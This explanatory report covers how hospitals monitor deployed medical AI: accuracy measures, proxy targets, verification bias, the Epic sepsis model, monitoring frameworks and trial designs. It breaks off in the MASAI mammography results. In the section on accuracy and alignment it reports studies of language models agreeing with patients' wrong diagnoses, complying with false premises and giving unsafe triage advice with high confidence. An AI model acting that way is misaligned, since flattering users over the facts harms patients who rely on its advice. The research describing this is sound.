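# Monitoring medical AI in clinical use and designing feedback that improves it without making it less safe

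## Medical AI in use: the systems, the basic measures and what "aligned" means

Medical artificial intelligence is software that learns patterns from past patient data and applies them to new patients. It estimates risks, analyzes images, or writes text for clinicians and patients. By 2024, about seven in ten American hospitals ran predictive models inside their electronic health records. Language models have since come into use for writing clinical notes and giving health advice to the public.

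A medical AI system that passed its tests before release may serve patients less well a year later. Patients, equipment and clinical practice change, clinicians respond to the system's outputs, and the developer may replace it with a new version. Monitoring means checking whether the system still does what patients and clinicians need. Feedback is information from everyday use that can help developers improve it.

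### Three kinds of system

A risk score is a number that a model assigns to a patient. For example, a hospital model might estimate, at discharge, the chance that a patient will be readmitted within 30 days. Nurses would then telephone patients whose score exceeds a threshold, ask about symptoms and check their medicines.

An image classifier does the same for a picture. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues tested Google's mammography system on past screening examinations of 115,973 women in the UK (*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, 2026). They then ran it on live examinations at 12 London sites, where its results did not affect care.

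Language models produce free text. An ambient scribe, for instance, turns the recorded conversation between clinician and patient into a draft note, which the clinician edits and signs. *Actionable Feedback* (Jeong, Byun and colleagues, 2026) analysed 30,000 encounters from one such product. Other language models advise patients with no clinician in between, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT Health, launched in January 2026. Text is harder to score than a number, because a note can go wrong in many ways and reviewers differ over which ones count. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) audited 565 notes from three commercial scribes and found at least one verified failure in 31.3%. Under other review standards, the share ranged from 28% to 97% of the notes sampled.

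Some systems stay fixed after release and others change. Feng, Phillips and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement*, call an algorithm "locked" if nobody may modify it after approval. The US regulator required this when they wrote. Locking prevents harmful updates, but it lets the model's performance decline as the hospital changes.

An updated model can improve on one kind of case but not on another. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares two releases of one mammography product. The newer release gave its highest score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, against 87.1% for the older. For interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screening rounds, the figures were 44.5% and 45.0% respectively.

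An outsider may not know which version of a consumer chatbot is running. Xiao, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, tested three chatbots through their public websites and could verify only the model name on the screen. The provider can change the model behind that name, or its hidden instructions, without telling anyone.

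### The loop after release

Once in use, a system becomes part of a feedback loop. Its output prompts a clinical action, the action affects the outcome, staff record what happened, and the developer may use those records to build the next version.

| Stage | Readmission score | Mammography classifier | Note-drafting model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | Risk between 0 and 1 | Suspicion score for the examination | Draft note |
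| Clinical action | A nurse telephones patients above the threshold | Radiologists read the images and call some women back | A clinician edits and signs |
| Outcome | The patient returns to hospital or stays at home | Tests find a cancer, or one surfaces later | Other clinicians treat the patient from the note |
| Record | Readmission within 30 days, yes or no | Screening result and later diagnoses | The draft and the signed version |
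| Next version | The developer refits the model on recent discharges | The developer retrains it or moves the threshold | The developer trains on the edits |

Systems in the second row can have a large effect. In MASAI, a randomised trial in the Swedish screening programme, mammograms that the software gave a low or intermediate score went to one radiologist and those with a high score went to two, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports that the trial found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women screened, against 5.0 with standard reading, and cut the reading workload by 44%. Because the score determined how many radiologists read each mammogram, it also helped determine which cancers they found, and so which ones the record contains.

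### The basic measures

Suppose the readmission model scores 1,000 discharges in a month, and 150 of these patients return within 30 days. Whether a patient returns is the reference outcome, or label. A label is the fact or expert judgement that an output is checked against. At the hospital's chosen threshold, the model flags 260 patients.

| | Readmitted | Not readmitted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
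| Flagged | 90 (true positives, TP) | 170 (false positives, FP) | 260 |
| Not flagged | 60 (false negatives, FN) | 680 (true negatives, TN) | 740 |
| Total | 150 | 850 | 1,000 |

Four proportions follow from these counts.

| Measure | In words | Formula | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | Share of readmitted patients whom the model flagged | TP / (TP + FN) | 90 / 150 = 60% |
| Specificity | Share of patients not readmitted whom it left unflagged | TN / (TN + FP) | 680 / 850 = 80% |
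| Positive predictive value (PPV) | Share of flagged patients who were readmitted | TP / (TP + FP) | 90 / 260 = 34.6% |
| Negative predictive value (NPV) | Share of unflagged patients who were not readmitted | TN / (TN + FN) | 680 / 740 = 91.9% |

The percentage of correct answers is a poor guide here. The model is correct for 770 of 1,000 patients (77%). A rule that flagged nobody would be correct for 850 (85%), but it would be useless because it would miss every patient who should be flagged.

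Sensitivity and specificity each describe one group of patients, the readmitted or the rest. The predictive values mix the two groups, so they also depend on how common readmission is. Writing *prev* for that frequency:

PPV = (sensitivity × prev) / [sensitivity × prev + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prev)]

If readmissions fell from 150 to 75 per 1,000 while sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, the model would flag 45 patients correctly and 185 wrongly, and its PPV would drop to 19.6%. About 80% of the nurses' calls would then go to patients who were not going to be readmitted, up from about 65%, even though the model separated the two groups as well as before.

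All four numbers belong to one threshold. Lowering it catches more of the 150 and wastes more calls. The AUC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarises performance over every possible threshold. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen readmitted patient has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who was not readmitted, with ties counting half:

AUC = P(S₁ > S₀) + ½ P(S₁ = S₀)

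Here S₁ and S₀ are the two patients' scores. An AUC of 0.5 means ranking no better than chance, and 1.0 means perfect ranking. The table above is not enough to calculate the readmission model's AUC, because it records only which side of one threshold patients fell on. If the yes-or-no flag were used as the score, the AUC would be 0.70.

AUC measures only how well a model ranks patients by risk. Calibration is the match between predicted risks and how often the event occurs, so among patients with a predicted risk of *p*, a fraction *p* should have the event.

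P(readmitted | predicted risk = p) = p

Of 100 patients scored at 0.30, about 30 should return, and the predicted risks of all 1,000 should add up to about 150. Halving every score would leave the AUC unchanged but make the model badly calibrated. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) reviews a study that found a similar problem in seven models of acute kidney injury followed for nine years. The models kept ranking patients about as well as before, but their predicted risks drifted away from the observed rates.

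A system can keep the same AUC on new data and still need a new threshold, as the mammography trial run showed. The AUC was 0.98 on both the old examinations and the live ones. But with the threshold the team had set on 2016 data, the system would have called back 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other in the first weeks of live running. The first human readers there called back 3.8% and 5.3% respectively, so Kelly and colleagues had to choose a new threshold.

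Each of these measures also has the weaknesses of its reference outcome. In the retrospective part of the same study, the system's sensitivity was 54.1%, against 43.7% for the first human reader, when the count included cancers found up to 39 months later. With the same software and images, the system's sensitivity was 91.3% when the count included only cancers that screening had found at the time. The second figure is higher because it leaves out the cancers that screening missed, but it is the only one available without waiting three years.

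### Accurate and aligned

A medical AI system is aligned when it serves the clinical goal that patients and clinicians have, within stated safety limits, and not merely a measurable proxy for that goal. A safety limit is a maximum rate of a named harm, such as missed emergencies, that the system may not exceed whatever it improves elsewhere. Accuracy is agreement with a reference outcome. Even the readmission score can be accurate without being aligned, because its clinical goal is that patients recover safely at home, and a ward could cut readmissions by discouraging sick people from coming back.

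Williams, Zannone and Mateen (2026), in *Alignment Plausibility*, call the gap between the intended signal and its substitute "proxy failure". Their example is the use of health costs as a measure of health need, which produced racial bias. Writing mainly about mental health support, they argue that developers should be able to show three things: an explicit statement of the values a system must serve, training that instils those values, and oversight that detects drift and slow harms during use. One value they take from clinical ethics is putting long-term wellbeing before immediate reassurance. This evidence would be useful, but it is an argument about how a system was made, and the rate of harm to patients still has to be measured to judge whether it is acceptable.

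The difference between accurate and aligned is easy to see in language models. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (Montgomery-Taylor, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2026), a framework written largely by Google staff, treats accuracy, safety and usefulness as separate requirements because a factually correct reply can still be dangerous. Xiao and colleagues had respiratory physicians grade answers to 150 patient questions separately for accuracy and safety. An answer that explained a disease well lost safety marks if it recommended the wrong level of care. On the 50 high-risk questions, ChatGPT-5.5 recommended less urgent care than the reference standard in 8% of answers, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 16% and Grok 4.1 in 22%.

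*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) reported the most publicised case of this kind. In that test, ChatGPT Health directed 33 of 64 emergency cases (51.6%) to an appointment within 24 to 48 hours instead of the emergency department. In one asthma case, its reply correctly identified mildly raised carbon dioxide as an early sign of failing ventilation, but then stated that the findings did not prove immediate respiratory failure.

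The 51.6% rate is a weak estimate of how often such systems miss emergencies. All 64 responses came from variants of four short written cases covering two conditions, asthma and diabetic ketoacidosis, and the system did not under-triage in any of 128 responses about textbook emergencies such as stroke. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) gave the same four cases to six other models. These under-triaged 17% of the time with the original wording and 50% when they answered in free text, but every free-text response counted as under-triage advised same-day care. The asthma reply is still a clear example of correct facts accompanied by unsafe advice.

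A model can also agree with a user who is mistaken, which researchers call sycophancy. *The Patient Is Always Right?* (Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on diagnosing 1,391 cases while a simulated patient insisted on a wrong diagnosis without offering new clinical information. On average, the models adopted the patient's diagnosis in 23.2% of conversations. When the wrong diagnosis was a plausible alternative to the correct one, Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 10.7% of conversations and GPT-5.6 Luna in 15.7%.

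Lack of knowledge does not explain all of this. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *When helpfulness backfires*, asked older models to explain why a drug was safer than its own brand-name version. Three GPT models complied in all 50 cases, although they had matched generic and brand names almost perfectly in earlier tests.

Training a model to sound friendlier can make it less accurate. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) retrained five models to sound warmer, and errors on medical examination questions rose by 8.6 percentage points. Scores on general tests of knowledge and mathematics hardly changed, except in the smallest model. Training the models on the same conversations in a cold style did not reduce accuracy in the same way, which suggests that the warmth itself caused the errors. A developer who rewarded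 friendliness and checked only the general tests would have missed the increase in medical errors.

Users may also not see how uncertain a system is. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026) found that the chatbots recommended care that was not urgent enough in 23 of 415 psychiatric emergencies. Their stated confidence was high in all 23 cases and in nearly all the others, so users could not use it to tell a doubtful answer from a safe one. The study also shows why the definition of "aligned" needs a goal as well as limits. A chatbot could avoid missing any emergencies by sending everyone to hospital, and 763 of the 786 wrong answers in the study recommended care that was too urgent.

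### The difficulty with data from use

Monitors need data from use to see whether a system is still safe, and developers need the same data to improve it. But the system has already altered the data by the time either group receives them. Suppose a nurse calls one of the 90 patients whom the readmission model flagged correctly and corrects a dose, and the patient stays at home. The record now shows a false alarm. This effect of a prediction on the outcome it predicts is called performativity, and with enough successful calls it makes a working model appear to be failing. A new version trained on that record would rate such patients as low risk, so the nurse might not call the next patient who needs it.

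Clinicians' corrections to draft notes have a related flaw. Jeong and colleagues estimate that more than 45% of the edited notes they studied contain at least one change that the model's input did not support, often because the clinician knew something that was not in the recording. A model trained to reproduce those changes would learn to invent information.

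## What counts as good performance once patients depend on the system

Before a hospital can tell whether a system is getting worse, it has to decide what the system should achieve and how to measure that from recorded data. If it chooses either badly, all later monitoring can show good results while patients do worse.

### The target

The best-known example is a commercial score that American health systems used to find patients with complex needs and offer them extra help. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer et al., 2019) compared the scores with signs of uncontrolled illness and found that Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score. In the very high-risk class, Black patients had 26.3% more chronic illnesses than White patients, according to Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*.

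The score predicted health care costs, which its developer used as a proxy for illness. Black patients had less access to care, so health systems spent less on them than on equally ill White patients. As a result, a Black patient had to be sicker to get the same score. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing the disparity would raise the Black share of patients receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

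Comparing the predictions with later spending would not have revealed the problem, because the score predicted spending well. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* (2026) argues that a conventional validity test would have found cost to be a reliable measure. The error was treating cost as a measure of need when some groups had worse access to care.

*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* recounts that Obermeyer and colleagues later developed a corrected algorithm that was fairer and more accurate. It also notes that their original finding was limited to one algorithm at one academic medical centre. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* uses the same case to examine how the choice of inputs affects which patients such a score selects. Inputs matter because some predict spending better than they predict sickness.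 For example, living close to a clinic could raise a patient's costs even if the patient is no sicker.

*A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* has developers check whether the prediction target is an appropriate proxy for patients' outcomes or needs. The readmission score's target is only partly appropriate, because a patient who dies at home within 30 days never returns to hospital and so counts as a success.

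### Reference outcomes that come late, or only for some patients

Measuring performance against even a well-chosen target requires a label for each patient. *Monitoring performance of clinical artificial intelligence in health care* (Andersen, Birk-Korch and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 39 sources on monitoring methods. Accuracy measures such as sensitivity and predictive value were the most common, appearing in 27 sources, but few sources gave reasons for choosing them. Only nine indicated that anyone had tested or used the method in a clinic.

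All of these measures depend on labels, which take time to collect. A patient discharged on 31 January has until 2 March to be readmitted. If the hospital tallies January's results in the first week of February, it will count some true positives as false ones, and the model's positive predictive value (PPV) will seem to have dropped. The hospital should therefore leave out patients whose 30 days have not yet passed. In the meantime, it can monitor the model's inputs and scores, which need no labels, but Andersen and colleagues caution that shifts in these relate to actual performance in highly unpredictable ways.

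Other labels exist only for patients who were tested. Suppose a classifier reads scans from 10,000 patients, 100 of whom have a disease that only a follow-up test can confirm. The classifier flags 500 patients, 70 of them correctly. Doctors test all 500, plus 950 of the 9,500 it did not flag, and find 3 of the 30 missed cases.

| Measure | All 10,000 patients | Tested patients only |
|---|---|---|
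| Sensitivity | 70 / 100 = 70% | 70 / 73 = 95.9% |
| Specificity | 9,470 / 9,900 = 95.7% | 947 / 1,377 = 68.8% |
| PPV | 70 / 500 = 14% | 70 / 500 = 14% |

This distortion is called verification bias. Sensitivity looks far too high because 27 of the 30 missed patients never had the test, so the record doesn't show those errors. If the doctors picked the 950 at random, the hospital can correct the estimate by counting each of them ten times, which turns 3 missed cases into 30 and lowers sensitivity to 70%. If they picked patients who looked ill, this correction doesn't work. Testing a small random sample of unflagged patients costs money and inconveniences people who are mostly well, but I know of no cheaper way to learn how many cases a system misses.

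A third difficulty arises when the label is a clinician's decision. At Mayo Clinic, a model called Control Tower looks for inpatients who need palliative care, which relieves symptoms in serious illness. Hospital records do not list that need directly, so the model predicts whether a clinician will request a palliative care consultation, as Faust, Wilson and colleagues explain in *Considerations for Quality Control Monitoring of Machine Learning Models in Clinical Practice* (2024). If doctors overlook a patient who needs the consultation, that patient is labeled as not needing it, and a model that overlooks the same patient is counted as correct. The palliative care team also monitors the model's scores, which can therefore influence the decisions used as labels.

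### Benefit within safety limits

With a target and usable labels, a hospital still needs more than one number. The definition of "aligned" in the previous section has two parts, a clinical goal and limits on harm, and it can be written as a constrained problem:

maximise B, subject to h(k, g) ≤ L(k) for every named harm k and every patient group g

Here B is the clinical benefit, h(k, g) is the rate of harm k in group g, and L(k) is the safety limit for that harm.

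A hypothetical triage system advises 10,000 patients, 500 of whom have an emergency. The hospital allows it to miss at most 5% of emergencies. The developer offers two updates.

| Version | Correct advice, all patients | Missed emergencies, all patients | Missed, patients without an interpreter | Missed, patients with an interpreter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 80.8% | 20 of 500 (4%) | 16 of 400 (4%) | 4 of 100 (4%) |
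| Update A | 90.1% | 40 of 500 (8%) | 32 of 400 (8%) | 8 of 100 (8%) |
| Update B | 90.3% | 20 of 500 (4%) | 8 of 400 (2%) | 12 of 100 (12%) |

The hospital should reject both updates, even though each raises the share of correct advice by more than nine percentage points by sending fewer healthy people to the emergency department. Update A doubles the number of missed emergencies and exceeds the limit on missed emergencies. Update B meets the limit overall, but it misses 12% of emergencies among patients who use an interpreter, three times the current rate.

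*Evaluating Algorithmic Bias in 30-Day Hospital Readmission Models* cites studies in which models predicting intensive care deaths, psychiatric readmission and asthma attacks performed worse for poorer patients. It adds that there is no agreed quantitative method for routinely checking deployed models.

Such checks take a long time in small groups. If the system's true miss rate in a group were 5%, the chance of it missing none of n emergencies would be 0.95ⁿ, which falls below 5% only when n reaches 59. Even if the system missed none, a hospital that sees one such emergency a month would need almost five years to rule out a 5% miss rate with 95% confidence, so it may have to pool data with other hospitals.

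### How much a false alarm counts

B itself needs a definition. A common choice for risk scores is net benefit, which counts the patients flagged correctly and subtracts the false alarms after giving them a smaller weight:

net benefit = TP / n − (FP / n) × p / (1 − p)

Here n is the number of patients, and p is the risk at which staff would be undecided about acting. If nurses think a call is barely worth making when the patient has a 20% chance of readmission, they accept four wasted calls for each useful one, so a false alarm has a weight of 0.2 / 0.8, or one quarter.

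The readmission model in the previous section flagged 90 patients correctly and 170 wrongly out of 1,000. Its net benefit per 1,000 patients depends heavily on p, while the net benefit of calling nobody is always zero.

| p | Wasted calls accepted per useful call | Call the flagged patients | Call everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | 81.1 | 105.3 |
| 10% | 9 | 71.1 | 55.6 |
| 20% | 4 | 47.5 | −62.5 |
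| 40% | 1.5 | −23.3 | −416.7 |

The AUC is the same in every row, but the model is the best of the three options only at 10% and 20%. If 19 wasted calls are acceptable for each useful one, the nurses should call everyone. If very few wasted calls are acceptable, they should call no one.

Net benefit cannot replace a safety limit. In the triage example, Update A produced 950 fewer false alarms than the current version but missed 20 more emergencies, which is 47.5 false alarms avoided for each extra miss. Net benefit would favour this update, even though it broke the safety limit, unless the hospital considered one missed emergency worse than 47.5 false alarms. Net benefit also assumes that acting on a correct flag helps the patient, which only a trial can establish.

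### The Epic sepsis model

A sepsis alert shows how much these choices matter. Sepsis is a life-threatening response to infection, and prompt antibiotics and fluids reduce deaths. Epic Systems, a large American supplier of electronic health records, built a model to warn of sepsis, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested the first version of Epic's sepsis model on 27,697 of the university's own patients. HealthDay's *Clinical Benefit of Epic Sepsis Model in Question* (2021) describes a retrospective study of 38,455 hospitalisations between December 2018 and October 2019. The AUC was 0.63, below the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. At a score of 6 or more, the model flagged 6,971 hospitalisations, including 843 of the 2,552 in which the patient developed sepsis, giving a sensitivity of 33% and a PPV of 12%.

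The system gave about 7.3 false alerts for each correct one. By the net benefit formula, a hospital unwilling to accept that many should have switched it off, and one willing to accept more than about 17 would have done better to treat every inpatient as a possible case. The system was better than both of these crude policies only for hospitals whose limit fell between those two numbers.

Wong's results differ from Epic's partly because the two analyses defined sepsis differently. In Michigan Medicine's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, the researchers said Epic's analysis was not wrong, but its definition of sepsis, based on billing codes, was imprecise and not clinically meaningful.

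A model's measured performance also depends on when its predictions are made. 2 Minute Medicine's *Artificial intelligence prediction model demonstrates limited potential for early sepsis detection* summarises a later study in which the model's AUC was 0.87 when the researchers used predictions from the whole hospital stay. The AUC fell to 0.62 when they used only predictions made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 0.47, no better than guessing, when they used only those made before the first sign of treatment. Much of the apparent performance may have come from data that clinicians generated after they suspected sepsis.

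Wong's hospital was not an outlier. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (2026) pooled three studies of the sepsis model and found an AUC of 0.65, with very large differences between sites. The model did worse in hospitals where sepsis was more common, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

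Epic has since replaced the model that these figures describe. The first version used the same fixed coefficients at every hospital. The second, released in November 2022, trains on each hospital's own data and uses a clinical consensus definition of sepsis. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026) followed 227,091 hospital stays in four American health systems and found AUCs between 0.82 and 0.92. Epic pointed to this result when TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance* reported the poor pooled figures.

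False alarms remained a problem despite the better ranking, since the same study found a low PPV and a high alert burden. The second version's results also depend on how sepsis is defined. Dutta, McMurry and Tasi applied several definitions in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026), and the model's ranking, precision and warning time all varied considerably. A hospital that changed its definition mid-year could easily mistake the effect for a change in the model.

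### Accuracy and dangerous errors in language models

For language models, the question is whether a hospital can track accuracy and assume that safety will follow. In *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models*, Wind, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) gave 34 models 200 multiple-choice radiology questions. A radiologist had marked in advance which wrong options could plausibly lead to serious harm, delay or mismanagement if someone acted on them. Choosing one of these counted as a high-risk error, and the error was "dangerously overconfident" if the model also gave much the same answer when asked repeatedly.

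Each model answered under six conditions. In three, it received the question alone, the question with a radiologist's short explanation supporting the right answer, or the question with that explanation and one distracting sentence. In the other three, the question came with passages from a single search of a radiology website, a report from a multi-step search, or as much retrieved text as would fit in the model's input. The last column below shows high-risk errors as a share of all wrong answers.

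| Condition | Accuracy | High-risk errors | Dangerous overconfidence | High-risk share of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 73.5% | 12.0% | 8.0% | 45% |
| Expert explanation | 94.1% | 2.6% | 1.6% | 44% |
| Explanation with distraction | 92.5% | 3.5% | 2.3% | 47% |
| Single search | 76.0% | 9.6% | 5.7% | 40% |
| Multi-step search | 78.1% | 10.3% | 8.0% | 47% |
| Maximum text | 74.0% | 10.6% | 6.0% | 41% |

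Accuracy and safety diverged most clearly between the two kinds of search. Moving from a single search to a multi-step one raised accuracy by 2.1 points, but high-risk errors rose too, by 0.7 points, and dangerous overconfidence by 2.3, so a hospital that compared only accuracy would have picked the riskier set-up.

The paper's title somewhat overstates these results. In every condition, between 40% and 47% of wrong answers were high-risk, so large gains in accuracy did bring large falls in dangerous errors. The rise of 0.7 points is between one and two questions out of 200 for an average model. Whoever wrote the expert explanation knew the right answer, so it is an upper bound and not something a hospital could install. The result supports measuring dangerous errors separately, particularly when two set-ups have similar accuracy, but it does not show that accuracy is irrelevant to safety.

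The test condition accounted for 45% of the variation in high-risk errors and the model family for only 8%, so a hospital should test the whole installation, including its search tool and source documents. Errors were also concentrated in certain questions. On the 15 worst, between 53% and 97% of the models made a high-risk error when given only the question. A random sample of routine cases could easily include no questions like these, so a test set needs to deliberately include known hard ones.

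All 34 models can run on a hospital's own computers, and they answered multiple-choice questions about text. Free-text answers need other methods, including grading by a second language model.

### Stanford's three layers of monitoring

Stanford Health Care has a routine for making these choices. *Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care* (Keyes, Callahan and colleagues, 2025) divides monitoring into system integrity (whether the software runs properly), performance (whether its outputs are accurate) and impact (whether it benefits clinicians and patients). Each AI system has a plan that sets out what to measure, when to review it, who must act if a measure changes and what they should do.

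*Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026) gives the metrics for seven automated tasks that language models perform on Stanford's patient records. The table's list of owners comes from OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis*, a vendor's summary of the framework, and is less certain.

| Layer | Metrics | Owner | Example of follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
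| System integrity | Failed requests, response time, records processed | Data and operations engineers | Repair a broken data feed |
| Performance | Agreement with clinicians' labels, PPV | Data scientists and clinical informatics staff | Retest after a model update, then keep or replace the model |
| Impact | Share of flagged patients who receive the intended care, time saved, cost | Business analysts and the department that uses the tool | Change the workflow, or retire the tool |

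Integrity checks catch faults that look like clinical change. At Mayo Clinic, Faust and colleagues saw a gradual fall in troponin tests, which detect heart damage. The laboratory had given the test a new code that the model did not recognise. The team fixed this by linking the new code to the old input. Stanford looks for similar faults by periodically re-extracting some reference patients' records and comparing them with the original copies.

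For each task, Stanford keeps a set of cases labelled by clinicians and uses it to retest performance whenever the supplier updates or withdraws the underlying model. Clinicians also mark whether they agree with individual outputs. When one tool suggested patients for hospice care, they agreed 81% of the time. The target agreement rate is only 10% for a tool that searches for infections after surgery, because Stanford designed it to miss few infections and accepts about nine false alarms for each real infection.

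Both percentages are calculated only from flagged patients, so they resemble a PPV and don't measure how many patients the tool should have flagged but didn't. Verification bias leaves this gap, and the labelled reference set can fill it if it includes enough of these missed patients.

The impact layer measures what happened next. Of the patients whom clinicians confirmed as suitable for hospice care, 20% received a referral. That figure could reflect patients' wishes, a shortage of places or a poor workflow, so somebody has to find out which before changing the model. OwnYourAI describes another case, in which a tool for finding peripheral artery disease (narrowed arteries, usually in the legs) fell short of its targets at an impact review. Stanford changed the workflow around the tool, and more patients then had the recommended diagnostic tests.

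Referrals and tests are only steps towards better health, and Stanford has no impact figure for some of the seven tasks. Collecting more data takes staff. Mayo's team needed six months to build its monitoring platform, although a routine check then took five to ten minutes, twice a week. The Institute for Healthcare Improvement warns that most health systems do not yet have the people or money to monitor clinical outcomes comprehensively.

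Hospitals therefore have to leave some measures out. When the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) chose measures for its AI scribes, a panel rated each candidate from 1 to 9 for importance and feasibility, according to UCSF's *IMPACC Monitoring*. Measures went forward if they scored at least 7 for importance and 5 for feasibility. This keeps the list manageable, but it would exclude a measure that scored 9 for importance and 4 for feasibility. The rate of missed cases among unflagged patients could well be such a measure, and a hospital that has set a safety limit on missed cases needs to measure it anyway.

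## Testing whether the system helps patients

A hospital can meet every accuracy target in its monitoring plan without knowing whether patients do better because of the system. To find out, it has to compare patients whose clinicians used the system with similar patients whose clinicians did not.

Such a comparison tests the system together with the people who use it. Even an accurate readmission score won't keep patients out of hospital if nurses are too busy to call them. Equipment also affects the result. *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation* (Fosset, Pensier and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for detecting diabetic eye disease that matched specialists on past images but failed in clinics in Thailand, where poor lighting and slow internet connections caused it to reject images or time out.

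### From past records to randomised trials

Developers usually start with retrospective testing, which means running the model on past patients' records and comparing its outputs with what happened. This is quick and can include many rare cases. But live data may differ from the stored records, and the clinicians who treated those patients never saw the outputs.

Shadow deployment, also called a silent trial, runs the system on live data but hides its outputs from the people giving care. One example, the London mammography run in the first section, showed that the system needed a new threshold before anyone relied on it. Because nobody acts on the outputs, they cannot alter the outcomes used to score them, but it also means that shadow deployment cannot show whether patients would benefit. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* notes that no formal guidelines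 exist for these tests, and Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) reports that teams run and measure them in very different ways.

A before-and-after comparison measures outcomes before and after people start using the system. *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout* surveyed clinicians before and after 30 days with an AI scribe. Burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8%, according to *Large Language Models in Surgery*. But the clinicians were volunteers, and the study had no control group. People who sign up when they are exhausted may feel better a month later even without the scribe.

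Comparing users with non-users over the same period avoids that problem but can create a worse one. In *Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest*, software raised alerts for 2,906 hospital patients. Cardiac arrests occurred in 1.06% of those whom staff reassessed or treated within 24 hours, and in 2.07% of the rest. Staff chose which patients to reassess or treat, so the groups may have differed from the start. A patient who had an arrest before anyone could respond might also have been counted as untreated, which would make responding look more effective than it was.

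A staggered rollout introduces the system in some wards before others. Suppose half of a hospital's wards start the readmission calls in March.

| Wards | Readmitted, February | Readmitted, March | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start calling in March | 15% | 12% | −3 points |
| Start calling later | 15% | 13% | −2 points |

A before-and-after comparison would attribute the whole three-point fall in readmissions to the calls. Judging by the other wards, readmissions would probably have fallen by two points anyway, which leaves one point attributable to the calls. If the hospital randomly chooses when each ward starts, the rollout becomes a stepped-wedge trial. *Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) is a protocol for testing a cardiac arrest alert this way. The main weakness is that every ward eventually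 gets the system, so no comparison group remains for measuring later effects.

In an ordinary randomised trial, researchers randomly assign who uses the system and study both groups over the same period. They often randomise clinicians instead of patients, because a doctor who learns something from the system's output for one patient may apply it to the next.

Research on sepsis alerts shows how a study's design affects the conclusions it can support. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* reviews four studies of these alerts, two of them randomised. In one randomised study, of 598 emergency patients, an alert combined with an automatic message to a pharmacist cut the median time to antibiotics from 3.0 to 2.3 hours. Patients also spent more of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital, a median of 24.1 days compared with 22.5. In the other, at a Thai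 hospital, the share of patients receiving antibiotics within an hour rose from 60.1% to 68.4%. The two non-randomised studies also reported effects on mortality, but their designs make it harder to attribute these effects to the alerts.

### Evidence for devices on the market

Few manufacturers have shown that their products help patients. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed every AI device that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared or approved by 5 December 2025. It linked 34 of the 1,357 devices (2.5%) to registered prospective trials. Only three devices were tested on patient-centred outcomes, such as death, serious illness or the ability to carry out daily activities.

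Most of the 34 trials measured diagnostic accuracy or another stand-in for health, and four were retrospective. Radiology accounted for 1,059 devices but only three of the trials. Most devices reach the market through a route called 510(k), which requires a manufacturer to show that its product is substantially equivalent to an existing one, but not that it benefits patients.

The true number of tested devices is probably somewhat higher, because the reviewers found trial registrations through links in the FDA's summaries and could have missed trials that began after clearance. But an earlier count was also low. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* covered 691 devices cleared up to 2023 and found six with a reported randomised trial.

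### Mammography screening in Sweden

The MASAI trial, introduced in the first section, is among the strongest tests of a medical AI system. Radiologists using the software found more cancers with less reading work, but that does not prove that women benefit, because some of those cancers would never have caused harm. The trial therefore used interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screening rounds, as its primary outcome.

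Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report the final results for 105,934 randomised women.

| Measure | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

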